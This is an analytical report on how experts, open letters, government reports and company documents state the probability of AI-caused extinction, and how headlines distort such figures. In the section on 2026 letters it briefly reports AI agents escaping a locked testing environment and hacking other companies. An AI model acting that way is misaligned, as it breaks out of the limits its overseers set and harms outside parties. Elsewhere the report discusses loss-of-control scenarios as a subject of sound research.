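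Adding a 100-year limit barely lowered the average. Respondents may think nearly all the danger falls within that period, or they may not have paid much attention to the limit.

The largest wording effect comes from an experiment by the tournament's organisers. They showed a group of college graduates the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then asked them to state the risk from AI as "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that this group's answers were almost a million times lower than those of graduates asked in the usual way.

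If AI researchers are like these graduates, their 5% could mean practically nothing, but Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, doubts that they are. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels they must enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have had more chances to compare it with other small risks, give numbers similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. These are good reasons to think that researchers who answer 5% don't really mean one in a million. They don't show that the 5% is accurate, and Grace describes the experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable.

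### Mean, median and "half of researchers"

Suppose 11 researchers give these probabilities of extinction:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 90%

The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 13.9%, because the person who answered 90% pulls it up. If that person had said 50% instead, the mean would fall to 10.3% and the median wouldn't move. All of these headlines would be true:

- The typical researcher puts the risk at 5%.
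- Researchers put the risk at 14% on average.
- Nearly half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction.
- Most researchers put the risk at 5% or less.

The third sounds far more alarming than the fourth, but they describe the same 11 people.

People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in the answers can move the median a lot. If one of the researchers who said 5% had said 10%, the median would double to 10%, while the mean would rise only to 14.4%. A median of 10% on one wording of the question and 5% on another may therefore reflect a fairly small difference in opinion.

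The real answers from 2022 closely resemble the invented ones. The median was 5% and the mean was 14%. Of the respondents, 48% gave at least 10% and 25% gave zero.

The median can also hide changes over time. It was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* From 2022 to 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the questions specifically about extinction or disempowerment hardly changed, so these declines don't clearly show that researchers had become less worried.

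### How one figure spread

In 2022, AI Impacts asked a random subset of its respondents the question about "human inability to control" AI. Of the 162 who answered, 81 gave a probability of at least 10%. Within a year, this became one of the best-known statistics about AI risk.

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, cited the survey result in a talk in March 2023. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* quotes Harris as saying that 50% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI". His statement kept the survey's wording about the cause but omitted disempowerment, and it described half of 162 respondents as half of all AI researchers.

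Later that month, Harris repeated the figure in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), a New York Times essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Aza Raskin. They restored the survey question's mention of disempowerment but left out its reference to humans being unable to control AI. They also wrote that over 700 researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had answered, but the survey sampled researchers who had published conference papers, regardless of employer. They open by asking whether you would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing, a risk that lasts only hours, whereas the survey question had no time horizon.

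A month later, Tegmark (2023) wrote in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance "of causing human extinction". This version left out the earlier references to disempowerment, loss of control and the size of the sample. None of the three versions mentioned that 83% of the people AI Impacts contacted hadn't replied. The two essays would each get a 3 in the count, flagged as borrowed.

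Sundin objected in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that the claim rests on 81 people out of 4,271 invited. That makes the survey sound worse than it was, because the 162 people who answered the question were chosen at random from the survey's respondents. They are therefore a fair sample of the respondents, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. When 661 people answered the same question in 2023, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%.

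The low response rate is a better objection. In the 2022 survey, 50% of respondents answered 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the nonrespondents would have answered below 10%, to 91%, if they would all have answered 10% or more. Narrowing that range requires evidence about who declined and why.

Some people did decline to take part in the 2023 survey because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused, and that critics thought the survey's wording promoted the idea of extinction. But Grace has fairly strong evidence that such refusals didn't produce the 5% median. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents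 who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, and so had little reason to seek out a survey about them.

Omitting the response rate was therefore probably less misleading than omitting the words. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and suspects it may not be much, since some respondents wrote in other disasters. Tegmark, however, assigned all of it to extinction.

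Later writers made different mistakes with the same surveys. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* correctly quotes the question about extremely bad outcomes and uses its 48% figure, but it calls the respondents conference "attendees" and omits the 5% median. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gave 5% as the chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity, but the median for the question about control was 10%.

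## Open letters, official reports and company documents

Only one of the documents below gives a numerical probability, and it takes that figure from another source. Unlike survey respondents, the signatories of an open letter all have to accept the same text. Official reports and share prospectuses similarly need approval from delegations or lawyers. Experts disagree so much about the probability of catastrophe that such documents are unlikely to include a number.

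### The 22-word statement of 2023

The best-known joint warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Hundreds of people signed its single 22-word sentence, which gives no probability: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. So did three winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the Canadian pop singer Grimes also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta did not sign.

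In a short introduction above the sentence, the Center says it wanted to make AI's most severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" that many experts take them seriously. For an opinion to be common knowledge, the people who hold it must also know that the others hold it. A public list of names achieves this without requiring signatories to explain why they signed.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told The New York Times that he kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or how to prevent them. He said a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. He was talking about policies, but a probability would have caused the same problem. In the previous year's AI Impacts survey, 48% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it no chance. The people who signed the statement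 were surely more worried than that on average, but some of them would not have signed if it had included the words "at least a 10% chance".

The statement gets a 0 because it ranks priorities, not likelihoods. Suppose someone sets priorities by multiplying the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. A 50% chance of a pandemic that kills 80 million people and a 0.5% chance of extinction, which would kill about 8 billion, both come to 40 million expected deaths. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.5% can therefore sign, as can someone who puts it at 50%, though the second person may think AI should rank above pandemics.

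DW complained that the sentence did not say what the risks were or how severe the signatories thought they were. That seems unfair, since the sentence used the word "extinction", and no risk is more severe. DW could fairly have complained that it did not say how likely extinction was.

The press release's headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". This compares the risks themselves, while the signatories had compared only how much attention they deserve. The headline would still get a 0, because "scale" could refer to the number of deaths rather than their probability. The release's only percentage comes from a poll in which 61% of Americans said they believed AI threatens humanity's future. That figure is the share of people who held this belief, not the probability of extinction.

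By November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 appeared under a new title, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The title now mentions extinction, but the sentence is unchanged and still gives no probability.

### Other open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Max Tegmark, organised several of the other letters. Its first, in January 2015, made news because Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it, but it doesn't count as an extinction warning. Most of the text is about what AI could do for people, and the closest it comes to a warning is a call for research on "avoiding potential pitfalls". A research agenda attached to the letter goes further by quoting a Stanford project that asked whether people might one day lose control of superintelligent systems that would threaten humanity. The agenda treats this as a question to investigate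 and gives no probability.

Two years later, the institute gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to agree on principles for AI. It kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of the attendees supported. One calls for planning against the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to "their expected impact". Expected impact normally means how bad something would be multiplied by how likely it is, so following this principle requires a probability. The Asilomar principles don't give one, so they score 0. Probably no figure would have won the support of 90% of the attendees.

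*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the institute's letter of March 2023, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It phrases its most serious warnings as questions, such as whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A question isn't strictly a claim, but the letter also states that such AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity", so it seems pedantic to leave out the letter, which gets a 0.

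The letter's footnotes are a better test of the method. The first one lists a dozen works as evidence of those profound risks, including *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0*, *Human Compatible* and Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith's report gives an explicit probability of AI catastrophe and the six premises behind it, but the letter doesn't quote that figure, and citing a work doesn't mean adopting its numbers. The same footnote cites a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who responded with a public statement criticising the letter for dwelling on hypothetical future risks. If a citation were enough to attribute Carlsmith's probability to the letter, it would also be enough to attribute the views of people who think the whole subject is a distraction.

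In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024), thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. They listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to loss of control of AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". "Potentially" is no more specific than "could", so the letter gets a 0. One of the thirteen, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the risk at 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, but the letter's wording had to be acceptable to the other twelve too.

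The thirteen also wrote that companies, governments and other experts had acknowledged these risks. Their footnotes quote some examples, none of which includes a probability. One comes from the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement between governments that mentions catastrophe but not extinction. A coder who relied on the letter's summary without checking the declaration would wrongly record 28 countries as having warned of human extinction.

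The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), also from the Future of Life Institute, mentions extinction only in its introduction, which lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to "even potential human extinction". The part that people signed calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. It seems reasonable to count the two parts together, because signatories saw both on the same page and the call for a ban makes little sense without the concerns behind it. The document is coded 0. A coder who counted only the signed part would have to exclude the document, but neither approach records a probability.

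As in 2023, the organisers published a poll alongside the statement. In the poll, 64% of American adults said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Neither campaign gave a percentage for the danger itself.

### Two letters from 2026 that don't count

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI, include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the letter the day after it came out. The timing helped, because a week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

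The signatories see "a real risk" that AI development speeds up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow it down. The letter is easily prominent enough to include, but it doesn't count as an extinction warning because it neither mentions extinction nor describes a loss of control as permanent. If it did count, "a real risk" would score 1.

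People who already worry about extinction can read it into the letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter increased his hope that "we will manage to not die". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment added to his signature that people must coordinate to slow down the race in order "to survive". Both were speaking for themselves, and other signatories may have wanted a slowdown for other reasons.

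The comments also show why a keyword search can't replace reading. Christian Ryan of Anthropic used "existential" to describe a US-supported effort that he considered vital to liberty and prosperity. A search for that word would have wrongly counted his comment as an extinction warning.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026 is also excluded. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of inconsistency for trying to be the first to build self-improving AI after warning that such AI could put too much power in a few hands and "escape human control". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", but they don't say whether they themselves think AI will escape control. Even Anthropic's warning, in their paraphrase, doesn't go as far as extinction or permanent disempowerment.

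Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), and again found wording that people with very different views could sign. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that one signatory was Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also signed. Verdon would presumably not have signed a statement that included a p(doom) Soares found acceptable.

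### Declarations and reports by governments

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They also mentioned "issues of control" and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern. The declaration doesn't count as an extinction warning, because a catastrophe can be far smaller than extinction.

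The British hosts' background material was less guarded. *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which the UK Government Office for Science published shortly before the summit, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI that people failed to control, though it added that many experts considered this very unlikely. A coder who included the paper would give it a 1. That wouldn't change the status of the text that 28 governments negotiated, because the paper is a separate publication by one government.

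The International AI Safety Reports grew out of the same summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs them, and about 100 experts contribute to each, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries. They are the closest thing AI has to the IPCC's climate reports, so their treatment of likelihood is relevant here.

The first full edition, from January 2025, defines loss of control as a future situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It notes that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. It reports broad agreement that AI at the time couldn't cause loss of control, but describes experts as divided on whether it might happen within the next several years. Some find it implausible, some find it likely, and some see a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because it would be so severe.

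The report's description is more informative than anything in the open letters. It gives a rough period and shows that experts disagree about likelihood as well as about what to do. But it omits the number of experts in each of the three groups and the probabilities they assign, so "modest" could mean 1% or 20%. If "implausible" means 0.1%, "modest" means 5% and "likely" means 70%, groups of 80, 15 and 5 experts would give an average of 4.3%, while groups of 20, 30 and 50 would give 36.5%. Both are compatible with the report's description.

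The IPCC attaches a probability range to the word "likely", although readers have trouble with its scale. The AI report gives no range for the word, so readers can't look up what the experts in the third group meant.

The 2025 report gets a 1, with a note that the words describe other people's opinions, because a "likely" taken from someone else should be flagged just as a figure would be. A coder who counts only the report's own assessment would give it a 0. The 2026 edition again describes the disagreement in words without giving a probability, so it gets the same code.

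### The insiders' estimates in the Gladstone report

*Defense in Depth*, by Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, is the exception among the documents in this section. The US State Department commissioned it from Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs officials on AI, and it came out in March 2024. It warns that advanced AI could, in the worst case, threaten humanity with extinction, and recommends emergency measures such as legal limits on the computing power companies can use to train a model.

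The authors also privately asked people at leading AI labs for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, but the authors cautioned that they were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

The report therefore gets a 3, flagged because the figures are borrowed, and a 0 when the count excludes borrowed figures. The estimates are also elicited, meaning that the insiders gave them because somebody asked. They are not the State Department's opinion. Headlines called the document a government report, but it carries a disclaimer that its contents don't necessarily reflect the views of the department or the US government.

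The estimates may not be about extinction. An incident could have global and irreversible effects while leaving nearly everyone alive, for example if someone used AI to steal and publish the medical records of a billion people. A strict coder could decide that the 4% to 20% isn't a probability of existential catastrophe and leave the report at 0, even with borrowed figures allowed.

Unlike almost every other figure in the record, these estimates can be checked, because their deadline has passed. The year 2024 ended without any such incident. The person who said 4% gets a Brier score of 0.0016, which is better than the 0.04 for the person who said 20%.

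A quiet 2024 doesn't prove much. It had a 96% chance if the lower estimate was right and an 80% chance if the higher one was, so it favours the lower estimate by only 1.2 to 1. If both people had kept making the same forecast, ten quiet years in a row would have favoured the lower one by about 6 to 1. Still, a 20% chance of disaster in a single year is very high. At that rate, the chance of getting through ten years is about 11%, so anybody who gave that answer either expected the danger to pass quickly or thought the world was in desperate trouble.

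### OpenAI's announcement and the safety frameworks

In July 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced on OpenAI's website that they would lead a team working on "superalignment", meaning ways to get AI that is much smarter than humans to follow human intent. They wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and could arrive within the decade.

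Both parts of that warning use "could" without a probability, so it gets a 0. In the announcement, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, and the team aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. Like the Science paper's spending target, these figures indicate how much effort the danger deserves, not how large it is. Leike did give a range of 10% to 90% when speaking for himself. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

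AI companies' safety frameworks set out what the companies will do if their models become dangerous. The frameworks could plausibly include probabilities, which other industries use to set limits. American aviation regulators, for instance, want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be no more likely than about one in a billion per hour of flight.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its rules on what a model can do, so nobody has to estimate the chance that a model will lead to disaster. It divides dangers into categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and sets levels of ability within each. If testers find that a model has reached a level, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or developing it further.

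The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, says that catastrophic risk includes existential risk, so this report counts it as a warning, with a 0 because it states no explicit probability. The April 2025 version sets its threshold at "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gives nearly the same examples of a catastrophe. Harm on that scale is far short of extinction, so this report excludes these two documents, even if the people who wrote them are worried about extinction.

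### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe the main risks to investors in a prospectus, such as competition, lawsuits and the loss of key staff. When Anthropic prepared to go public in 2026, it also had to consider the risk of AI causing human extinction. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how the company's lawyers would deal with this risk and included its own draft of the passage.

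Anthropic made the prospectus public on 26 October. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors, more than four times as many as in Meta's.

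Anthropic's IPO filing refers to concerns that advanced AI systems, without enough safeguards and oversight, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse, copy or weaponise them, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. The phrase also appeared in an earlier draft, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had described a month before.

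Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic acknowledges concerns about extinction even "within our organization", which suggests that it doesn't want to present them only as the opinion of outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company is playing down the danger "quite a lot".

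The criticism of the passage's tone is fair, but the passage still belongs in the count because it names existential risk outright and appears in Anthropic's prospectus, which exposes the company to lawsuits if it misleads investors. It is coded 0. A stricter coder might exclude the prospectus, arguing that reporting a concern isn't the same as making a claim.

Elsewhere, the filing gives figures for revenue, losses and computing commitments that Mills reports total $750 billion. It also warns that the harm from an AI catastrophe could be so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it, but it estimates neither the likelihood nor the size of such a loss. American securities rules require companies to describe their material risks but not to estimate the probability of each. One market strategist told Ortutay that the rules make companies outline their risks "in a very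 clear way".

The prospectus gave no probabilities, but news coverage of it did. Nolan's article on the filing gives Amodei's personal p(doom) of 10% to 25% right after the quotation about existential risks. A photo caption in the Straits Times report gives Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10%. Including these estimates was reasonable, but someone who coded the prospectus from either article could easily give it a 3.

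### The documents compared

| Document | Year | Code | Figure | What it warns of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | 2017 | 0 | None | Existential risks |
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | 2023 | 0 | None | Machines that replace people, loss of control of civilisation |
| Statement on AI Risk | 2023 | 0 | None | Extinction |
| OpenAI's superalignment announcement | 2023 | 0 | None | Disempowerment or extinction |
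| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first version | 2023 | 0 | None | Catastrophic risk, including existential risk |
| Gladstone report | 2024 | 0, or 3 with borrowed figures | 4% to 20% during 2024, from lab insiders | Extinction, though the figure is for "global and irreversible effects" |
| *A Right to Warn* | 2024 | 0 | None | Loss of control and extinction |
| International AI Safety Report | 2025 | 1, for experts' views | None | Loss of control, up to extinction |
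| *Statement on Superintelligence* | 2025 | 0 | None | Disempowerment or extinction, in the introduction |
| International AI Safety Report | 2026 | 1, for experts' views | None | Loss of control |
| Anthropic's prospectus | 2026 | 0 | None | Existential risks |
| Future of Life Institute letter | 2015 | Excluded | None | "Potential pitfalls" |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first version | 2023 | Excluded | None | Thousands of deaths or vast damage |
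| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Excluded | None | Catastrophic harm |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | 2025 | Excluded | None | Thousands of deaths or injuries, or vast damage |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 2026 | Excluded | None | AI beyond people's understanding or control |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | 2026 | Excluded | None | AI that escapes control, as Anthropic's own warning |

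None of the eleven included documents gives a probability of its own. Counting figures quoted from other sources would add the Gladstone report, making the share one in eleven (9%), provided the coder accepts "global and irreversible effects" as an existential catastrophe. The exclusions make little difference, because none of the six excluded documents contains a probability of catastrophe, and including them would lower that share to one in seventeen.

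## Interviews, social media posts and testimony

Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risks without giving a probability, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Individuals are likely to state probabilities more often than institutions do, because they don't need anyone else to agree to a number. Their warnings are also the hardest to code. Many people give a figure only when asked, and most of the public then hears it from a headline.

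### Signatories who gave a number elsewhere

The one-sentence 2023 statement contains no probability, but at least eight of its signatories have since given one.

| Person | Figure | Year | Event | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Over 50%, or 10–20% after allowing for other people's views | 2024 | Existential threat from AI | Question-and-answer session |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Told a journalist |
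| Dan Hendrycks | Over 80% | 2023 | "p(doom)", undefined | Unclear |
| Jan Leike | 10–90% | 2023 | "p(doom)", undefined | Accepted an interviewer's range |
| Victoria Krakovna | About 20% | 2023 | Her own death from AI before 2100 | An interviewer asked |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | 2023 | "AI doom", undefined | Unclear |
| Emad Mostaque | 50% | 2024 | AI wipes everyone out, at any time | Unclear |
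| Dario Amodei | 25% | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Told Axios |

All eight figures in the table score a 3, but the table leaves out signatories who haven't given a figure. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are a fairer sample, though a tiny one, because they are chosen for running a laboratory rather than for giving a figure. Of those three, only Amodei has gone beyond saying that the risk is above zero or big enough to take seriously.

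Hinton gave both figures in the same session in June 2024. The higher one is his own reading of the arguments, and the lower one is what he believes after considering that other well-informed people are less worried. For example, if someone's own estimate is 50%, the people they respect average 5%, and they give their own estimate a quarter of the weight, their overall estimate is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 16%.

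People can honestly quote either of Hinton's figures as his p(doom), so they can choose whichever suits them. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives only the figure above 50%. News stories in September 2026 mostly used 10–20%, which Axios described as the chance that AI causes human extinction. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) dates the 10–20% figure to Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023. Unless Hinton also gave it then, anyone using that article to plot the figures by year would place this one a year too early.

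Bengio's code differs in almost every role, though he may have believed the same thing throughout. The 20% he gave on his own gets a 3. The Science paper he wrote with 24 other people gets a 0, and the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, gets a 1 for reporting experts' opinions in words.

Hendrycks's p(doom) changed much more, rising from about 20% to over 80% in two years. He organised the one-sentence statement and co-wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* in 2023, but this change does not appear in either document.

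Kokotajlo's estimate has changed little. He put the risk at 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, 70% in 2023, and 70–80% in April 2025. Between the 2023 and 2025 estimates, he signed *A Right to Warn*, which gives no figure.

### Figures that interviewers produced

Leike's interviewer suggested a range of more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." His answer still counts as a 3, but he might never have published a range if the interviewer hadn't suggested one.

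The interviewer asked Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100". She said "like 20 percent or something", off the top of her head. Her answer has a date and no conditions, so it is more fully specified than the other seven in the table. A strict coder would still exclude it because it is about her own death, not human extinction. She could die in an AI disaster that most people survive, or AI could kill everyone in 2090 after she has died of something else.

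People in the field are often asked for a probability, and those who have been asked a few times will have a number ready when a journalist calls. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, recalls a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was "say your name and give p(doom)".

### Amodei's 25% and his essays

Amodei gave Axios a figure of 25%, but Axios has also reported a range of 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". The 25% could be the top of his range or a later, more pessimistic estimate, so it is unclear whether he has become more worried. Both versions get a 3.

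Amodei (2026) approaches the danger differently in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he asks people to avoid "doomerism". He uses the term for treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way as well as for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling.

By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens by calling AI's risks "serious" and lists losing control of AI systems alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but gives no odds for any of them there. The opening of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains what he dislikes about odds. He recalls people who imagined building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He thought this was fundamentally wrong, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

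This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that a single p(doom) is defeatist, and it has the same limits. A single probability can account for the different choices people might make. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is 40% likely if companies race and 10% likely if they slow down, and considers the two equally likely. Their overall probability is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. They could give Axios the 25% and still write an essay arguing for a slowdown, and including the 40% and 10% would strengthen the essay.

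Amodei keeps the 3 from his interview whatever the essays contain, as long as they fall in the same period.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after only four months there. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which weakens the theory that he was advertising the company, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

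Coxon announced his departure in a thread on X. In the first post he wrote that the two companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that the post had 169 million views by mid-month.

That post doesn't mention extinction. Coxon's extinction warning came later in the thread, where he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published two days after he resigned, shows 24.1 million views for this later post. Axios's scoop quotes the "could kill us all" sentence but attributes the announcement's 115 million views to it.

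Over the next three days, Coxon became steadily more specific:

- His extinction post gets a 0. It has only a bare "could", and it reports what other people believe.
- He then told TIME that there was "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong", in an interview reprinted as The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. This gets a 1.
- On 11 September he went on the gossip programme TMZ Live. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) reports him as giving a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check. This gets a 3, with a note that the wording is TMZ's.

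Coxon counts as someone who gave an explicit probability, but a coder who read only the thread that made him famous would record that he gave none.

In the same post as the extinction warning, Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If he is right, a tally of published warnings can measure what those people are willing to say in public, but it understates how worried they are.

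### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the thread began. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's page shows 40.2 million views for this reply, more than for the extinction post he was agreeing with.

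Taken literally, the two statements make Hubinger, who stayed, more pessimistic than Coxon, who quit. Hubinger's figure is an unconditional minimum, while Coxon's 10% applies if companies don't get things in check. If Coxon thinks they might, his overall estimate must be lower. For example, if he gave them an even chance of acting and thought this would cut the risk to 2%, his overall estimate would be 6%. This may read too much into a paraphrase on a gossip site, but a coder who drops the condition would record the two men as agreeing.

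Most of the other insiders who joined in gave no probability. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. His warning states no probability, so it scores 0. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him alongside Coxon and Hubinger.

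Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was responding directly to Hubinger's post, which gave a figure. "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction," he wrote, but he thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to stay on the narrow path between the bad outcomes. The statement scores 1 because needing luck implies that the bad outcomes are likely. It is also one of the few cases where someone says publicly that they don't have a number.

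Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up all his equity for "a 1% higher chance we make it out of this situation alive". A program searching for percentages would count this as an estimate, but the 1% is the improvement he would trade his equity for. Readers can infer almost nothing from it about how likely he thinks disaster is.

The three people in the Axios story show how much timing affects the count. On 9 September, one of them had given a probability. Two days later the count was two, because Coxon had since given his on television. Nothing suggests that his opinion had changed.

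### What headlines did to "more than 10%"

Hubinger's estimate has four parts that a headline can distort: the minimum probability, the event, the period and the speaker. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept all four. It attributed the figure to an Anthropic safety researcher and gave the period as ten years.

The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, omits that Hubinger's 10% was a minimum. The article quotes the original post, so a careful reader can correct this. The article's first sentence makes a less obvious error by saying that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in Hubinger's post. The added condition turns an overall estimate into a conditional one and makes the situation sound much better, since a reader can assume that somebody will install the safeguards.

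*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) garbles the warnings most thoroughly. The headline attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon, drops the "more than", and replaces Hubinger's time frame of the next decade with 2030, the end of the decade Coxon referred to. The key points listed below it correctly credit Hubinger with odds above 10% within the next decade. By coincidence, Coxon did give a 10% figure on television the day after the article came out, but over ten years.

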